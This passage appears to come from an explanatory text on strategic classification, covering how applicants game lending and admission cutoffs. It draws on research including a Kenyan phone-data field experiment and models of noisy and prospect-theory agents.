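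The lender also needs a comparison group, because people who raise their scores may differ from others with the same original scores. It could record scores first, tell a random half of applicants about the cutoff, and later lend to everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.7. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level, it would need about 350 people in each half. If it hadn't recorded original scores, it would have to lend to applicants at every level and look for a difference between 50% and 52%, which takes about 9,800 people in each half. To find out who improves, it would have to repeat the comparison within each group. It would also have to run the comparison again if it changed the weights on its features, since different weights can lead the same people to put their effort into something else.

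## Testing whether people respond as the model says

In the standard agent model, applicants know the rule exactly and choose their best response to it. If real applicants respond less, or less precisely, a lender that relies on the model may set its cutoff too high. This would put an extra burden on qualified applicants without making the lender more accurate.

### A spike at the cutoff and a gap below it

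If applicants are fully rational, they should gather at the cutoff and leave an empty range below it, which a lender could check from scores alone. In the running example with a cutoff of 0.7, a fifth of applicants should have a score of exactly 0.7, and none should have a score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Jagadeesan and colleagues consider two common ways to relax the model and find that the gap remains under both. The first lets costs differ between people. If raising a score costs half the applicants 5 per unit and the other half 10, fewer applicants move, but those who do still go to 0.7, and the range from 0.6 to 0.7 stays empty. The second lets agents respond only approximately as well as they could. Some then go past the cutoff, but nobody stops just short of it, because that would cost something and gain nothing.

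Luck makes more of a difference. Suppose an applicant's final score can differ from the one they aimed for by up to 0.05 either way, with every value equally likely. Rational applicants who need to raise their scores aim for 0.75 to be safe, and their final scores are spread between 0.7 and 0.8 instead of forming a spike. The gap shrinks to the range from 0.6 to 0.7. If luck can move a score by up to 0.2, aiming 0.01 higher costs 0.05 but raises the chance of a loan by only 0.025, so nobody games the rule and there is no gap. A smooth distribution is therefore evidence against perfect control over scores, but people may still be acting in their own interest.

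### Credit scores, restaurant ratings and exam marks

Jagadeesan and colleagues look for spikes and gaps in three existing datasets. One contains American credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, but the distribution looks smooth, with people at every score.

This is weak evidence against the model. As Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use other information and different cutoffs, which would replace one large spike with several small ones. People who aren't about to borrow have no particular reason to reach 620, and people who raise their scores by paying off debts can't easily choose the exact result. But the data do show that not everyone responds perfectly to a single cutoff of 620.

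Restaurant ratings on Yelp are a cleaner test because the same rule applies to every restaurant. Yelp rounds the average rating to the nearest half star, and an extra half star can bring in many more customers. A restaurant that averages 3.74 over 50 reviews shows 3.5 stars, but one fake five-star review would raise its average to 3.76 and its display to 4 stars. Anderson and Magruder (2012), cited by Jagadeesan and colleagues, found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points. This shows that precise gaming was rare, but it doesn't show why, and the model also predicts no jump if a fake review costs more than the extra half star is worth.

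New York's high school exit exams did produce the predicted jumps. Until reforms in 2012, teachers deliberately adjusted marks while grading, which made them pile up just above the cutoffs. Dee and colleagues (2019) found that the jumps disappeared after the reforms largely ended this practice. Students still had good reason to reach the cutoffs, but they couldn't choose an exact mark by studying harder, as teachers could when grading.

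The exams are the most informative of these cases because they show what happens when control over the mark changes. They suggest that the standard model fits agents who can set a feature directly, such as a spammer who edits a message or a family that buys books up to a required number. It fits less well when agents' effort has an uncertain effect on the feature.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

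In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report a field experiment in Nairobi that measured how people responded to real rules with money at stake. They built a smartphone app that resembled the "digital credit" apps popular in Kenya, which decide on loans from how applicants use their phones. The 1,557 participants let the app record over 1,000 measures of their phone use. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to its guess about them, such as whether they had a high income.

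Participants received a new challenge each week. In some weeks, the app offered no incentive to change anything, which revealed people's normal behaviour. In others, it paid for one specific behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random and used the responses to estimate what each change cost people.

People did respond to these simple offers, mostly as expected. They found it easier to change how many texts they sent than how many calls they made, and hardest to change how many calls they received. Their responses were roughly proportional to the payment, which supports the assumption that costs rise with the square of the change. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

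In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. Some knew only this, while others also saw the formula (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Those who saw the formula could also move sliders on the screen to see what different behaviour would earn.

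Across all the challenges, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour among people who saw the formula were in the direction it rewarded. Among people who had to guess the formula, the figure was only 38.5%, so they changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than in the right one.

Individual responses were too noisy to show whether people found their best response. In the high-income challenge, the standard formula paid 0.625 cents per call made and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. Given the estimated costs, the average person's best response was to make about one more call that week and send about 11 fewer texts. People who saw the formula made 14 more calls and sent 18 fewer texts on average, but the standard errors were 13 and 11.

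The researchers also tested a rule that allows for gaming. They trained a standard rule on people's normal behaviour and a robust rule on the behaviour they expected once people responded to it. The robust rule puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. The table gives each rule's typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error), which measures how far payments were from what people's true characteristics called for, over all the challenges:

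| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error if people see the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error if they don't see it | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error if they see it | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased the error by 23% compared with keeping it secret, while publishing the robust rule instead increased it by only 9% over the same baseline. So a model of gaming was useful for designing a rule, even though it greatly overestimated how much gaming would harm the standard rule. For the high-income challenge alone, the published robust rule also did better than the published standard rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

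This experiment supports Jagadeesan and colleagues' broader point that responses are noisy even when people can see the rule. They cite it as evidence that people both overshoot and undershoot a cutoff, but it doesn't show that because the formula had no cutoff. The wording of the challenge suggested a yes-or-no guess, but the payment changed gradually with each call or text.

Participants may also have been better prepared than ordinary loan applicants. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers used focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, and every participant heard a discussion of how to do it.

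A lender that wants to build such a rule needs to know the costs. Björkegren and colleagues tested whether they could estimate them by asking people hypothetical questions instead of running an experiment. The answers implied that changing the number of calls made was about 1.4 times as costly as changing the number of texts sent, while the ratio estimated from the experiment was about 14. According to the model's predictions, a rule based on the survey would still have achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement when guessing income, but none of it when guessing intelligence.

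### Misjudging which feature counts

Even people who see a rule may misread it. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a user study in which participants responded to an algorithm by deciding how much to invest in each of several features. The cost of changing a feature rose in steps, so putting everything into one feature was not the best choice.

People tended to underestimate the importance of the most important feature and overestimate that of the least important one. The bias was stronger with more features or more uneven weights. When the weights were similar, some people instead put too much into whichever feature started lower.

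Ebrahimi and colleagues model this by assuming that agents respond perfectly to the wrong weights. For example, suppose the university adds three times the test mark to twice the essay mark and requires a total of 30, but applicants believe that both marks are multiplied by 2.5. As before, marks go up to 10, and each extra point costs 0.30 on the test and 0.10 on the essay.

| Original marks (test, essay) | Best response | What the applicant does | Result |
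|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | nothing, already accepted | spends 0.20 on the essay | accepted, 0.20 wasted |
| 8, 1 | spend 0.20 on the essay | spends 0.30 on the essay | accepted, 0.10 wasted |
| 2, 7 | spend 0.70 on both | spends 0.30 on the essay | rejected |
| 3, 9 | spend 0.20 on both | nothing, expects to be accepted | rejected |

Applicants who are strong on the test spend too much because they underestimate how much their best mark counts, while those who are strong on the essay spend too little. If the test is the better sign of quality, the university's weights may also lose some of their value because applicants don't respond to them.

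Unlike people who know that the rule is partly hidden, these applicants are confident in the wrong weights, so they have no reason to leave a margin for error. A university could reduce the problem by using fewer features, or by telling applicants what they still need instead of just publishing the weights. The sliders in the Kenyan app did something similar.

### When some people never respond

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a small departure from the standard model can greatly change what happens when a decision-maker keeps retraining. In the running example, a lender started with a cutoff of 0.5 and kept refitting until the cutoff reached 0.6, where it stayed. If even a small fixed share of applicants never respond, 0.6 is no longer a stopping point.

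Suppose 10% of applicants at every score never change it:

1. The cutoff climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 as before.
2. At 0.6, everyone who responds has left the range between 0.4 and 0.6. The only people still there are those who never respond.
3. Those of them who score between 0.5 and 0.6 are more likely than not to be qualified, so the lender's data now favour a cutoff of 0.5.
4. The lender lowers the cutoff to 0.5, applicants respond to it, and the climb starts again.

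If half the applicants never respond, the cutoff reaches about 0.58 and then falls back. If 90% never respond, it falls back after reaching about 0.55. The cutoff settles only if everyone responds or nobody does.

The general theorem assumes a single feature and a cutoff rule. The chance of being qualified must rise steadily with the feature and pass one half inside the feature's range. The people who never respond must be a random share of the population, and the rest must follow the standard model, with costs that change continuously and rise with distance. Under these assumptions, no cutoff is even locally stable, meaning the decision-maker can always improve its accuracy on the current data by moving the cutoff slightly.

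The practical harm may be small. With 10% of applicants not responding, accuracy in the running example goes back and forth between 0.714 and 0.74. A lender also needs to know whether the people it rejects would have repaid, and without that information it may stay at 0.6. The result also doesn't affect a lender that commits to a cutoff, since its best cutoff just moves from 0.7 to 0.68.

The result weakens the argument that a lender can choose a lower Nash cutoff, impose less burden and still have no reason to change its rule. When a few applicants are unresponsive, no such cutoff exists, so a lender that wants to be lenient has to commit to a lenient rule.

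### Why the standard model leads to the strictest cutoff

A lender that designs its rule for perfectly rational applicants will also choose a higher cutoff than it would for most other kinds. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for a single feature, again assuming that the chance of being qualified rises with it. They compare the standard model with every model of behaviour that meets two conditions:

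- nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth
- nobody who would get in under one cutoff would be rejected under a lower one

Under some further technical conditions, the standard model's best cutoff is at least as high as that of any other model in this class. Raising the cutoff never reduces social burden, so the standard model's burden at its best cutoff is also at least as high as any other model's at its own.

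In the running example, a cutoff of 0.7 keeps out everyone who starts below 0.5, so raising it would exclude only more people who are probably qualified. If some applicants raise their scores less than they could, the lender may do better with a lower cutoff. When half of the applicants never respond, the best cutoff is 0.6, and the social burden is 0.36 instead of 0.57.

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude from this that, morally, a decision-maker shouldn't choose the model of behaviour that imposes the greatest burden if several models are plausible. Their argument is strongest when the decision-maker has no evidence that people respond as well as the model assumes. The designer of a spam filter, for instance, may have such evidence, which would weaken the argument.

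The first condition fails if anxious applicants are willing to spend up to 1.5 to get a loan worth 1. They could then raise their scores by 0.3, so the lender's best cutoff would be 0.8, with a burden of 0.85. The second condition fails if a low cutoff makes people careless, just as a student who would work hard for a difficult exam might fail an easy one.

### Two models of imperfect agents

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response. Each agent sees the rule with a random error, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and responds perfectly to what they see. If the cutoff is 0.7, an applicant who starts at 0.6 and believes the cutoff is 0.68 would raise their score to 0.68 and be rejected. If they believed it was 0.75, they would raise their score more than necessary, and if they believed it was 0.85, they would not try to reach it.

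The errors smooth out the spike and fill in the gap, which guarantees at least one locally stable rule even if some people never respond. The model also meets both conditions of the result about burden, because agents never spend more than they think acceptance is worth. In the researchers' simulations, larger errors led to a lower best cutoff and a lower burden. A decision-maker could estimate the size of the errors by asking people what they think the rule is, without first trying out a rule that might do harm.

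The main weakness is the assumption that agents take what they see at face value. About half of the applicants who try to reach the cutoff then fall slightly short, however small the errors are. With tiny errors, the best cutoff in the running example would be about 0.6, and its accuracy would be 0.74. Real applicants would probably leave themselves a margin, as they might with a secret rule.

Lv and colleagues base their model on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. It changes the standard agent in three ways:

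- Losses count for more than equal gains, so the effort of changing a feature may feel larger than it is.
- People judge an outcome against a reference point, such as what they expected to get. Someone just below what they see as the target may make a small effort, while someone far below gives up.
- People overestimate small chances, so they may try for a place they are unlikely to get.

Lv and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a rule designed for rational agents can then fail. In "over-defence", the decision-maker guards against gaming that doesn't happen. If applicants in the running example perceive every cost as twice its real size, they raise their scores by at most 0.1. A cutoff of 0.7 then shuts out those who start between 0.5 and 0.6, and accuracy is 0.74 instead of 0.75. In "under-defence", the decision-maker guards too little against gaming. If applicants fear rejection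 so much that they will spend 1.5 to avoid it, the same cutoff lets in people who start as low as 0.4, and accuracy is again 0.74.

Lv and colleagues attribute under-defence to people who overshoot the rational response. With a single cutoff, though, it makes no difference whether an accepted applicant stops at 0.7 or goes on to 0.75. The lender makes new mistakes only if people who would otherwise have stayed where they were try to reach the cutoff.

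Prospect theory can therefore imply either a higher or a lower cutoff. Loss aversion alone can make people give up, because effort feels like a loss, or try harder, because rejection feels like one. Lv and colleagues report that their method performs well on synthetic and real datasets under a range of biases, but a lender would still need to find out which biases its own applicants have, and guessing could mislead it. In the Kenyan data, Björkegren and colleagues found that people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, although loss aversion might suggest the reverse. One possible reason is that some behaviours are harder to reduce than to increase.

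### Full rationality as a cautious assumption

A common defence of the standard model is that it covers the worst case, so the decision-maker should do at least as well as predicted if real people are less skilled at gaming than the model assumes.

The defence works for a lenient rule but not for a strict one. The table shows the lender's accuracy in the running example when different shares of applicants respond perfectly and the rest don't respond at all:

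| Published cutoff | All respond | Half respond | None respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Fully rational applicants are the worst case for a lender with a cutoff of 0.5, but the best case at the model's recommended cutoff of 0.7, because the lender then relies on qualified applicants to raise their scores.

A lender that knew how many people would respond could adjust its cutoff, but it might still do worse than with rational agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that biased agents can leave a firm better or worse off. The firm is worse off when enough qualified people give up or fall short and enough unqualified people overshoot and are accepted.

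The school with three possible test scores is an extreme example. Half its applicants are qualified and start at 1, while the rest start at 0. Requiring a score of 2 gives perfect accuracy if everyone is rational, as does requiring a score of 1 if nobody responds. But suppose only half of each group respond. Requiring a 2 rejects half of the qualified applicants, while requiring a 1 admits half of the unqualified ones. The school can then classify at most 75% of applicants correctly, even if it knows exactly how many people respond.

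The standard model is conservative in a narrower sense. At a cutoff of 0.7, nobody who starts below 0.5 gets a loan, no matter how many applicants try to raise their scores, as long as none of them spends more than the loan is worth. A lender that mainly wants to avoid bad loans can therefore use the model as a safeguard. A lender that cares equally about wrongly rejecting people needs evidence that qualified applicants will raise their scores to the cutoff, such as the share of people just below it who do so.
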